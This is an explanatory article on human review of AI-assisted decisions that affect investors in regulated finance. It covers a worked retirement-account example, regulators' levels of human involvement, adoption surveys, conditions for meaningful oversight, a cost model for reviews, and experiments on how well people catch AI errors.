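# Human review of AI-assisted decisions that affect investors in regulated finance

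## How does an AI output become a decision that affects an investor?

In regulated finance, human review is a person's check of an AI system's output before or after that output takes effect. Banks, brokers, asset managers and insurers use AI to draft investment advice, summarise research, place trades, score loan applications and handle claims, and their regulators often expect a person, the reviewer, to look at the result. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), through which the world's market regulators coordinate their work, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025). It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

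An output of that kind changes nothing by itself. It becomes a decision when a person, or another piece of software, acts on it.

### From draft to trade

Suppose a 61-year-old client has 200,000 dollars in a retirement account, 40% of it in shares and the rest in bonds. Overnight, an AI tool run by her adviser's firm combines her record (age, income, planned retirement date, answers to a risk questionnaire) with market prices and the list of funds the firm offers. It drafts a recommendation to move the account to 80% shares, with a letter giving reasons. In the morning, the adviser opens the draft, approves it and gets the client's agreement. The orders go out, and by the afternoon the client owns different assets.

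If shares then fell by 30% while bond prices stayed the same, she would lose 48,000 dollars with the new mix, compared with 24,000 dollars with the old one. Suppose she had also told the adviser by phone that she plans to withdraw 60,000 dollars in two years to pay off her mortgage, but nobody entered this in her record. The draft could then be wrong for her even if it was consistent with everything on file.

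The suitability rule here requires recommending only investments that fit the client's aims, means and tolerance for risk. Her aims include the mortgage. Her means include whatever she could live on if the account shrank, and her tolerance is how large a fall she could bear, which a questionnaire measures only roughly. The same 80% in shares might be quite ordinary for a client of 30, so nobody can judge suitability from the funds alone.

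The adviser learns the client's circumstances and recommends what to do. A broker-dealer is a firm that buys and sells securities, as a broker for customers and as a dealer for its own account. In the example it carries out the orders, though many broker-dealers also make recommendations. A portfolio manager chooses what a fund or an account holds, often with the client's standing permission to trade without asking each time. When a client has given that permission, she doesn't approve each trade, so one fewer person can stop the draft from becoming a trade. Legal titles differ between countries, and one firm may do all of these jobs. AI is used in each of them. IOSCO found firms using it to support automated advice ("robo-advising"), investment research and algorithmic trading.

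### Where a person can step in

The adviser's approval is the most visible check, but people can intervene before and after it. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the document offers practices that firms can choose from, not a binding standard. For an investor, the seven stages reduce to five points where people can intervene.

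At the design stage, people choose which data the tool takes in and what it may recommend. A simple limit, such as no more than 60% in shares for anyone within five years of retirement, would have blocked the draft before any adviser saw it. But the designers often work for an outside supplier. In the latest survey of UK financial firms, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they built themselves, only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers.

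The next step is testing before launch. The FSB distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, from validation, which confirms that it performs as intended in realistic conditions. A tester could run the advice tool on several hundred invented clients near retirement, some with incomplete records, and count how many it advises to invest heavily in shares, a pattern that is hard to see from a single letter.

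The adviser's approval of each output is the only point before money moves at which somebody considers the particular client, and the only one at which the phone call about the mortgage could make a difference. If the adviser rejects or changes the draft, that is an override.

Once the tool is in use, someone monitors its outputs in aggregate for drift or unusual clusters. The FSB suggests that firms track overrides and use the patterns to improve both the system and its oversight. Lewis Silkin reports that the UK firms surveyed commonly used human approval and pre-launch review, but were much less likely to use continuing monitoring and periodic review.

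The last opening for human review is the complaint. The FSB calls this contestability and gives the example of a customer who appeals against an AI-enabled loan denial. The client with the retirement account can complain only after the trades, and only if she notices that something is wrong. She at least has a regulated firm to complain to, while people who act on a general-purpose chatbot's answers do not. Only 40% of consumers realise this, according to a figure from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Among 18- to 40-year-olds who are fairly new to investing, about 80% have turned to AI for help with it, the same article reports.

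### Which decisions are material

Firms cannot give every output the same attention, so they sort their uses of AI by materiality, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

The FSB defines materiality from the firm's side, as the importance of an AI use to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet key legal and regulatory obligations, including those towards customers. It treats possible harm to the firm or its customers separately, as risk, so an AI use can have low materiality but high risk. The FSB's example is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with tools, which performs a minor task but has access to a large amount of sensitive data. Under this definition, one client's retirement account is barely material to a large bank. The advice tool as a whole might well be material, because the bank owes duties to every client whose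 account the tool affects.

From an investor's point of view, a decision is material if it can noticeably change her money, her rights or her access to a service. IOSCO comes closer to this view in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*, a set of non-binding tools for supervisors issued on 25 May 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets*, 2026). According to a Mondaq bulletin's summary of the toolkit, supervisors look at how severe the harm to clients could be, how many clients and what type of client it could reach, and whether the firm can put it right. IOSCO lists suitability among the client-protection issues.

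In the example, severity depends on the client as well as the sum. The 200,000 dollars may be nearly all she has, but it would be a small share of the savings of a client with 10 million. The number of clients affected also matters, because software can repeat the same error across many accounts. If the tool has the same blind spot for 5,000 clients with accounts of this size, the problem affects a billion dollars of client money, but advisers see it only as separate letters that each look ordinary.

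Reversibility is harder to judge because the firm can sell the new funds and buy back the old ones only at that day's prices. If the adviser spots the mistake the next morning, undoing it probably costs little. If shares fall 30% before anyone spots it, the firm would owe her about 24,000 dollars to put her where she would have been. IOSCO's test is about redress, which is slightly different from reversal. Compensation can make up for a loss that nobody can undo, provided that the client complains and the firm pays.

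These ratings can change. The FSB notes that firms often start by using AI in non-critical work and extend it as they gain confidence, and it recommends a fresh assessment when that happens. This matters because firms in the UK regulators' 2024 survey classed most of their uses as low in materiality, and The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* gives a small number of affected customers as one of the reasons. A tool rated low partly because it affects only 50 clients needs to be reassessed if it expands to 5,000.

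### IOSCO's four levels of human involvement

IOSCO's toolkit also sorts AI systems by what a person must do before their output takes effect. The definitions below follow the Mondaq bulletin. The right-hand column applies each level to the retirement account.

| Level | What the system can do | The 200,000-dollar move |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act on its output. A person uses the output or ignores it, at their discretion. | The adviser reads the draft, makes up his own mind and enters any orders himself. |
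| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves. | The orders wait in a queue. When the adviser clicks "approve", the system sends them. |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves. | At nine the system notifies the adviser of the orders. At noon it sends them, unless he has stopped it. |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement. | The system moves the account overnight. Adviser and client find out from the statement. |

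The important dividing line on this scale is between "in the loop" and "on the loop". If the adviser is ill and doesn't respond, the account stays as it was when he is in control or in the loop, but when he is on the loop, the trades go through at noon because his silence counts as consent. Both of the lower rows also assume that the client has given permission in advance, since nobody asks her on the day. Some clients would accept that. In an April 2026 survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers for the FCA, 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals set beforehand.

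At the bottom level, people still design, test and monitor the tool and answer complaints, but no one considers the individual client before her money moves.

Institutions define these labels differently. The FSB uses "human-on-the-loop" to mean that a person intervenes periodically or only where necessary, as when a chatbot handles routine enquiries and alerts staff if a customer sounds frustrated. IOSCO's definition requires that an adviser have the chance to veto a particular trade, but under the FSB's looser definition a firm could say it has a human on the loop even if no adviser ever had that chance.

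A single transaction can also involve several levels. The adviser may be in the loop for the recommendation, while the broker-dealer's algorithm splits the resulting order into small pieces and times each one without anyone's approval. Firms can also choose the level by amount. The FSB describes human approval for transactions above a certain value as one control for agents handling customers' funds, so a firm might hold the 200,000-dollar move for an adviser and let a 50-dollar adjustment run. The level depends only on who has the power to stop an output, so an adviser who approves forty drafts in ten minutes still counts as in the loop.

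### How many firms use AI, and how much of it runs alone

Most of the larger financial firms now use AI somewhere, and very few report letting it act alone on anything that affects a client's money. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, up from 75% in 2024. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed. The results describe only the firms that took part, and their answers date from the summer, since Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) urged all firms to complete the survey by 31 July.

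Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms respond. A UK government survey in early 2025 found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, while the regulators' figure was about 75%. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both figures and notes that large firms across the economy adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. AI use in the 2026 survey was also concentrated among larger firms. Lewis Silkin report that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the highly material ones.

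*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 81% of the firms it surveyed worldwide had adopted AI. The firms surveyed included 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions. Four of the five most common uses were back-office work, led by process automation at 79%, and much of this AI is not involved in investment decisions.

In the British survey, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. By contrast, a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 62% of financial firms have deployed agents and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Practice is unlikely to differ that much between two surveys in the same year,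 so the respondents probably meant different things by autonomy. An agent that searches files and writes a memo unprompted is autonomous in one sense, even though it has no power over anyone's account.

The Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, also reported a figure of 2%, but it is not directly comparable with the 2026 figure, which is a share of firms and covers only agents. In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, with 24% semi-autonomous (able to make a range of decisions but designed to call on a person for critical or ambiguous ones) and 2% fully autonomous.

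Hong Kong's securities regulator found less use of agents, but some of it was in trading-related activities. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that the regulator's survey of July and August 2026 covered 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates. Of the respondents, 30% used agentic AI in their business and another 25% were piloting it. Other tasks included retrieving data and drafting text, and the degree of human involvement varied.

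Firms remain cautious about letting AI make trades. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of the UK respondents expected agents to execute trades, approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites a *Financial Times* report of 13 November. An adviser therefore usually still has to approve the draft before any order goes out, at least at the firms that answer surveys.

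## What makes a human review meaningful?

A human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. An adviser who approves forty drafts in ten minutes spends fifteen seconds on each, long enough to read little more than the client's name and the headline figure. The phrase "human in the loop" can describe either kind of review. Schwab (2026), in *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*, warns that clients are at risk when AI vendors use the phrase as a "verbal safety net".

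In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board described oversight as meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and contrasted this with box-ticking. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, adds that higher-risk uses need more intensive oversight, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The list is sensible, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer needs ability, authority and incentive, or whether anything is missing.

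### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and work out what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They argue that oversight is effective only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

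Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The adviser has it if clicking "reject" keeps the orders from going out. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to work a pseudo-option, and their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An unattractive option is still real, so the adviser has causal power even if rejecting a draft means an hour of explaining himself to his manager, though he may be reluctant to use it.

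Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The adviser does not need to know how the tool weighs each answer in the risk questionnaire, but he must know that his client plans to withdraw 60,000 dollars for her mortgage, or at least know enough to ask her about large withdrawals.

A person has self-control if they can choose any course open to them and follow it through. Exhaustion and intoxication take it away, as does a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders. Boredom is probably the most common threat for an adviser, since the fortieth letter of the morning looks much like the ones before it.

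A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. An adviser whose bonus depends on moving clients into share funds could approve the draft even if they knew about the mortgage, had full authority to reject the draft, and were fully alert.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a $50 adjustment requires less knowledge than a $200,000 move. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to settle how much is enough. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it makes the definition less useful as a test, because two firms could give their advisers very different amounts of time and information and both claim to have met it.

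They also argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Firms can instead name someone as responsible without giving him the means to prevent harm, which creates what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of human control. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Overseeing a drone is very different from reviewing decisions about a retirement account, but the result hints that taking away a reviewer's authority may also weaken his sense of knowing what is going on.

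Gaube and colleagues instead define effectiveness by results, so oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. An adviser might meet all four of Sterz's conditions and still overlook the mortgage, while a careless one might reject the draft for a bad reason and save his client 24,000 dollars by luck. The practical advantage of Sterz's conditions is that a firm can check them before anyone loses money. Measuring results takes many reviews, but without them a firm can't know whether its well-equipped advisers catch anything. The conditions are best understood as making good results likely.

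### From the four conditions to the adviser's desk

To meet the four conditions, a firm arranging a review needs to provide six things: information that doesn't come from the AI, competence, time, authority, an incentive to look, and a record.

Independent information matters most in the running example. The tool wrote both the recommendation and the letter of reasons from the same client record, so checking the letter against that record can't show the adviser what is missing from it. He needs his notes of the phone call, or the chance to ring the client.

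The order in which the reviewer sees things matters too. Sterz and colleagues point out that a system's output anchors people, so they selectively notice information that fits it. One remedy is to show the reviewer the output only after he has made up his own mind. The adviser could write down a range for this client, say 30% to 50% in shares, before opening the draft, and a recommendation of 80% would then stand out. Another remedy, making people think about the case for a while before they decide, partly counters the anchoring, although they like the system less for it.

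Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes their four conditions easier to meet, rather than as a condition itself, since a competent person is more likely to know what to look for and to act on it. Here, competence means knowing that a client within five years of retirement has little time to recover from a fall in share prices, and knowing where this particular tool tends to go wrong. A law-firm article on Mondaq argues that reviewers must understand when an AI process can be trusted and how to test it, as well as how it works. Training can help if it confronts people with real system errors, because an adviser who has never seen the tool fail has little idea what a failure looks like. The skill may also fade with disuse. The same article cites a 2025 survey in which about 60% of financial services leaders worried that over-reliance on AI could hold back their employees'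 critical thinking.

The time reviews take is easy to calculate, and a firm that skips the calculation can make every other provision useless. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to read the draft, four to check it against the record and four to go through the call notes. Forty drafts at ten minutes each take six hours and forty minutes. A firm that sets aside one hour a day for this work has time for only six reviews, whatever its policy requires. It can hire more advisers, slow the tool down, or select which drafts need a full review, and Sterz and colleagues list such preselection among the things that can help a reviewer. But the selection can only use data the firm holds. A filter that flags clients with large planned withdrawals would miss this draft, because nobody entered the withdrawal.

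An adviser can lack real authority over a recommendation even when the reject button works. He may be able to reject the tool's draft but not correct the record behind it, so the tool produces the same recommendation every night. If he has to reject it again every morning, he will probably let it through at some point. He may also need a supervisor's signature to reject a draft but not to approve it.

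That last arrangement also damages the incentive. Sterz and colleagues note that a duty to explain oneself can make people more attentive, but can also deter them from overriding an output if they then have to file a report. An adviser who suspects an error but can't prove it then has a reason to let it go. Asking for a short reason with every decision, including approvals, would remove the imbalance. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, which is a better target than the number of drafts cleared per hour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, concludes that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but that designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflict of interest from reviewing badly. More interesting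 work won't solve the problem if, for example, the firm earns higher fees on share funds than on bond funds.

A record of the review does little for the client on the day, but it lets other people tell whether the adviser reviewed the recommendation or just clicked a button. If the system stores only the word "approved" and a time, a half-hour review looks the same as a fifteen-second glance. A useful entry would record what the adviser consulted, the range he had in mind, what he changed and why. The reason is the most valuable part, because a note such as "client needs 60,000 dollars in two years" corrects the file for every later recommendation, while "rejected" alone does not.

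### Checking facts, checking reasoning, judging suitability

An adviser who truthfully says he reviewed the draft could mean any of three different kinds of work. Suppose the letter justifies the move to 80% in shares on the grounds that the client will leave her money invested for ten years.

| Check | What the adviser compares | Result for the retirement account |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The figures in the letter with the firm's records | Her age, balance and current holdings are all correct. |
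| Reasoning | The recommendation with the reasons given for it | Over ten years, a large share holding is at least defensible. |
| Suitability | The recommendation with the client's aims, means and tolerance for risk | She needs 60,000 dollars in two years, and the new mix leaves only 40,000 in bonds. |

The draft passes two of the checks and fails the one that matters. With 80% of 200,000 dollars in shares, she would have to sell at least 20,000 dollars' worth of them to pay off the mortgage, at whatever price they fetched that month. Under the old mix she holds 120,000 dollars in bonds and could pay it off without selling a single share. (Both figures ignore growth and tax.)

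The three checks also need different resources. Software can do much of the fact-checking, which is mostly comparing one field with another. Checking the reasoning takes someone who understands investment well enough to notice a missing step or an unstated assumption, in this case the ten years. To judge suitability, the adviser needs to talk to the client or have good notes of what she has said. A firm under pressure will tend to favour the fact check because it is quick and produces visible corrections. An adviser can reach a respectable override rate by correcting a misspelt fund name in every third letter, without ever considering whether any of his clients should own the fund.

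### Validating a model and reviewing its output

Testing a model before launch and reviewing its outputs find different errors, so neither can replace the other. Firms sometimes overlook this when they answer doubts about their reviewers by pointing to pre-launch testing.

Validation measures how a model performs across many cases. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the simpler model already in use. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed it. Someone checking the new model's trades one at a time would have struggled to discover either problem, because both involve patterns across many cases.

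Validation estimates how often a tool makes mistakes. The draft recommends that firms set their thresholds before they see the results, so the adviser's firm might decide to launch the tool if no more than 2% of its test letters are unsuitable. If the rate is exactly 2%, the firm can expect about 20 unsuitable letters in every thousand, but it won't know which ones they are. Output review is meant to find them. The tester can't do this because he works with invented clients and has never spoken to the woman with the mortgage. The adviser sees only one letter at a time, so can't measure the overall rate. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction between real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects a single output before it does harm, and systemic oversight, in which somebody monitors the system in aggregate and retrains or redesigns it.

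The draft lists closer human oversight among the controls a firm can add when a model's test results are disappointing. It notes that such controls are often temporary, used until the firm fixes the underlying fault. Adding reviewers to a weak model makes sense only if they have the time and information to catch the kinds of errors the tests found.

Large US banks now have less official guidance on validating the newest kinds of AI than on validating older ones. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks test, approve and monitor their models. It applies to AI in general but explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The agencies plan to ask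 for information on those systems, KPMG (2026) reports. Until that leads to new guidance, a bank that uses a language model to draft advice letters has to decide for itself how to validate the model, and if it does this badly, whoever approves the letters has more errors to catch.

### When a review is worth its cost

A ten-minute review costs money, and it sometimes stops a draft that was fine. Whether it is worth having depends on six quantities:

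- p, the defect rate, is the share of outputs that are defective.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of defective outputs that the reviewer catches.
- f, the false-stop rate, is the share of sound outputs that he stops by mistake.
- L is the loss avoided each time he catches a defect.
- C is the cost of stopping a sound output.
- r is the cost of reviewing one output.

The chance that an output is defective and that the reviewer catches it is p·d, so each review saves p·d·L on average. The chance that an output is sound and that he stops it anyway is (1 − p)·f, which costs (1 − p)·f·C on average. He also has to be paid for every review, whatever he finds. Review therefore pays when

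p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·C + r

In this invented example, an advice tool produces 1,000 drafts, and the advisers who review them catch 60% of the defective ones and wrongly stop 5% of the sound ones. The table compares a tool that gets 2% of its drafts wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong.

| Per 1,000 drafts | 2% defective | 0.5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 20 | 5 |
| Caught | 12 | 3 |
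| Missed | 8 | 2 |
| Sound drafts stopped | 49 | about 50 |
| Stops that are correct | 12 of 61 (20%) | 3 of 53 (6%) |

With the better tool, an adviser who stops a draft is right about once in 18 times, compared with once in five before. His skill hasn't changed, but there are three-quarters fewer defects to catch, while the number of false stops barely changes because nearly all the drafts are sound in both cases. Any reviewer who sometimes stops sound work will be right less often when he stops a draft as the model improves. It feels to him as if he is usually wrong to doubt the tool, and he may well respond by doubting it less. This is one route to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it lowers d just when defects have become rare and hard to spot.

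Suppose that catching a defect saves 5,000 dollars on average, that stopping a sound draft costs 100 dollars in delay and extra work, and that the ten minutes an adviser spends on each review cost 20 dollars. With the weaker tool, 1,000 reviews save 60,000 dollars and cost 24,900, of which 20,000 is the advisers' time. With the better tool, they save 15,000 dollars and cost almost the same, so the firm loses about 10,000. The reviews break even at a defect rate of roughly 0.8%.

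These results depend on the reviewer. With the weaker tool, the saving disappears if the detection rate drops below about 25%, which could easily happen if advisers lack call notes or stop paying attention. Too much suspicion also loses money. An adviser who rejected every draft would save 100,000 dollars by catching all 20 defects, but he would also stop 980 sound drafts, bringing the total cost to 118,000 dollars. Delay can be far more expensive in trading than in retirement advice, because prices move while the order waits. If a false stop cost 1,000 dollars instead of 100, reviewing the weaker tool's drafts would lose money as well.

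The formula favours bad reviews because it compares a review with no review at all. By that standard, even the fifteen-second glance is worthwhile. It costs 50 cents of an adviser's time, or 500 dollars per 1,000 drafts, so finding a single 5,000-dollar error, such as an order with an extra zero, would more than cover its cost. That may be a good reason to have someone glance at every draft, but a glance is still not a judgement of suitability. The ten-minute review has to be compared with the glance, and in the invented case with the weaker tool, it is still much the better choice.

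Preselection can save the firm money while letting more unsuitable advice reach clients. Suppose the firm can sort the weaker tool's drafts so that 200 of them contain 15 of the 20 defects, and it reviews only those 200. The advisers catch nine defects, and the net saving rises from about 35,000 dollars to about 40,000 because the firm no longer pays for 800 reviews that find little. But eleven bad drafts now reach clients, up from eight, so three more clients get unsuitable advice.

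Averages can also hide the losses that matter most. With the better tool, review didn't pay when each defective draft cost a client 5,000 dollars. But if one defective draft in a hundred would cost a wealthy client a million dollars, and the others still cost 5,000 each, the average loss per defect rises to 14,950 dollars. Catching three defects per 1,000 drafts then saves clients about 45,000 dollars on average, against review costs of 25,000, so review pays again. This assumes that advisers catch the disastrous drafts as often as the ordinary ones. A disastrous draft would turn up only about once in 20,000, so a firm could go for years without seeing one, and review would look like a waste of money in each year's budget.

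The size of L also depends on whose loss the firm counts. The firm pays r, and the client bears L unless the firm compensates her. A firm that counts only the compensation it expects to pay will review too little, because some clients will never find out their advice was wrong.

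## How well do people catch AI errors in experiments?

The 60% detection rate in the worked example was invented. Measured rates vary widely, even within one study. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran an experiment for the FCA in which people judged an algorithm's credit decisions. Between 31% and 95% of them caught an error, depending on what had gone wrong and how the lender explained its decision. Most other studies report how often people and AI together reach the right answer, rather than a detection rate. That measure combines the errors people caught with the correct outputs they changed to wrong ones.

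Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag, which psychologists call errors of commission and omission. Suppose the firm's tool puts a warning on any draft for a client who will soon need cash. The 61-year-old's draft carries no warning, because nobody entered her mortgage plans. If the adviser has doubts about 80% in shares but approves the draft because the tool is usually right, he makes an error of commission. If he takes the missing warning to mean that she plans no withdrawals, and so doesn't ask, he makes an error of omission. It is much harder to train him to question a missing warning than a number on the screen. Most experiments give people a recommendation to accept or reject, so they measure errors of commission better than errors of omission.

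People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, called algorithm aversion. This raises the false-stop rate, and in some experiments it is the bigger problem.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers.

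The results came in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted them to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. A positive g means that people and AI together did better than whatever they were compared with.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
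|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

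If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average human-AI combination at about the 74th percentile of people working alone. A g of −0.23 puts it at about the 41st percentile of the better partner working alone. So AI helped people, but on average the stronger partner did better alone than the two did together.

The relevant comparison for a financial firm depends on its alternatives. If the law requires a person to decide, the alternative is a person without AI, and AI's help is a large gain. If the firm could let the tool run by itself but adds a reviewer for safety, the reviewer may lower average accuracy. The reviewer could still be worth having, because small and ruinous errors count equally in average accuracy.

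In one of the pooled experiments, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right 55% of the time about the reviews and 81% about the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

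These figures limit what the detection rate could have been. For every 100 bird pictures, the AI got 27 wrong and the combination got 10 wrong, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, the combination got 31 wrong, four more than the AI alone, so participants introduced more errors than they corrected. A detection rate of 12% and a false-stop rate of 10% would produce that result, but so would rates of 39% and 20%. A firm that knows only its combined accuracy therefore can't tell whether its reviewers intervene too rarely or overrule too many correct answers.

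Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The results fit this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis because the pattern comes from comparing different experiments. The results also vary widely, and the researchers attribute very little of that variation to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular review. The main comparison slightly understates how well people and AI do together, because it measures them against whichever scored higher alone, and that score may have been partly luck.

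The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, so the average results are out of date. The pattern linking results to relative skill may last longer. Human-AI combinations tended to gain when the people were more skilled than the AI and to lose when the AI was more skilled. If that pattern holds, a gain from human review is likely to turn into a loss when a model overtakes its reviewers.

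### Explanations can make errors harder to see

Across the pooled experiments, explaining to reviewers how the AI reached its answer made no significant difference, and neither did telling them how confident the AI was. Belton and colleagues' experiment helps to explain why, because it separates errors by type.

Researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults through an online panel and asked each to imagine being five different applicants for credit. For each applicant, participants saw a profile, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

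Two of the five decisions were correct. In a third case, the algorithm rejected an applicant because its data included a debt-collection account that he had never had. It rejected another, who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of his available credit, based solely on the number of debt-collection accounts. The last applicant earned £280,000, but the algorithm never considered income.

Some participants saw only a list of the available data, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. Others saw the factors the algorithm used and how much each counted, along with their sources and averages. Another group also saw the exact decision rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The table gives the share of each group that judged correctly.

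| Decision | Data only | Factors and weights | Factors, weights and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong rejection: false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong rejection: one factor decides | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong rejection: income ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The explanations helped participants slightly in spotting the false data, which they could find by comparing two entries, but made them less likely to notice faults in the algorithm's logic. Adding only the rule cut detection of the single-factor error from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense.

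Participants who saw the weights were better at naming the most important factor, by 16 to 18 percentage points, and more of them felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. They were no better at saying what part the algorithm played in the decision, and those who also saw the rule did 12 points worse on that question. On average, participants who saw the weights also judged the decisions less accurately. Advisers could therefore tell their firm that a tool's explanations are helpful even if the explanations lead them to catch fewer errors.

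These participants were consumers, not trained staff, and Belton and colleagues warn that the results may be specific to their simplified algorithm. Still, the pattern matches the difference between checking facts and judging suitability. The ignored income is the closest equivalent to the missing mortgage, and about half the participants overlooked it even with the least harmful explanation. Participants could see the income, whereas the adviser's screen doesn't mention the mortgage.

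### When professionals oversee a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of the experiments with professionals who do this kind of work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Of these, 44% had more than five years' experience, and 55% often used decision-support software.

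The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had first done a summing task and played a trust game, in which each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, the bankers to lend to and the HR staff to hire. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

A third of the professionals chose without AI recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

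The professionals followed the discriminatory AI about as often as the fair one, and didn't follow either much. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. As it was, they earned no more than colleagues without AI.

Yet the discriminatory AI still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. A bias too small to notice in a single choice can change the overall result because it always works in the same direction. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough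 to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, though the professionals' problem was more that they overrode the AI in the wrong cases than that they followed it blindly.

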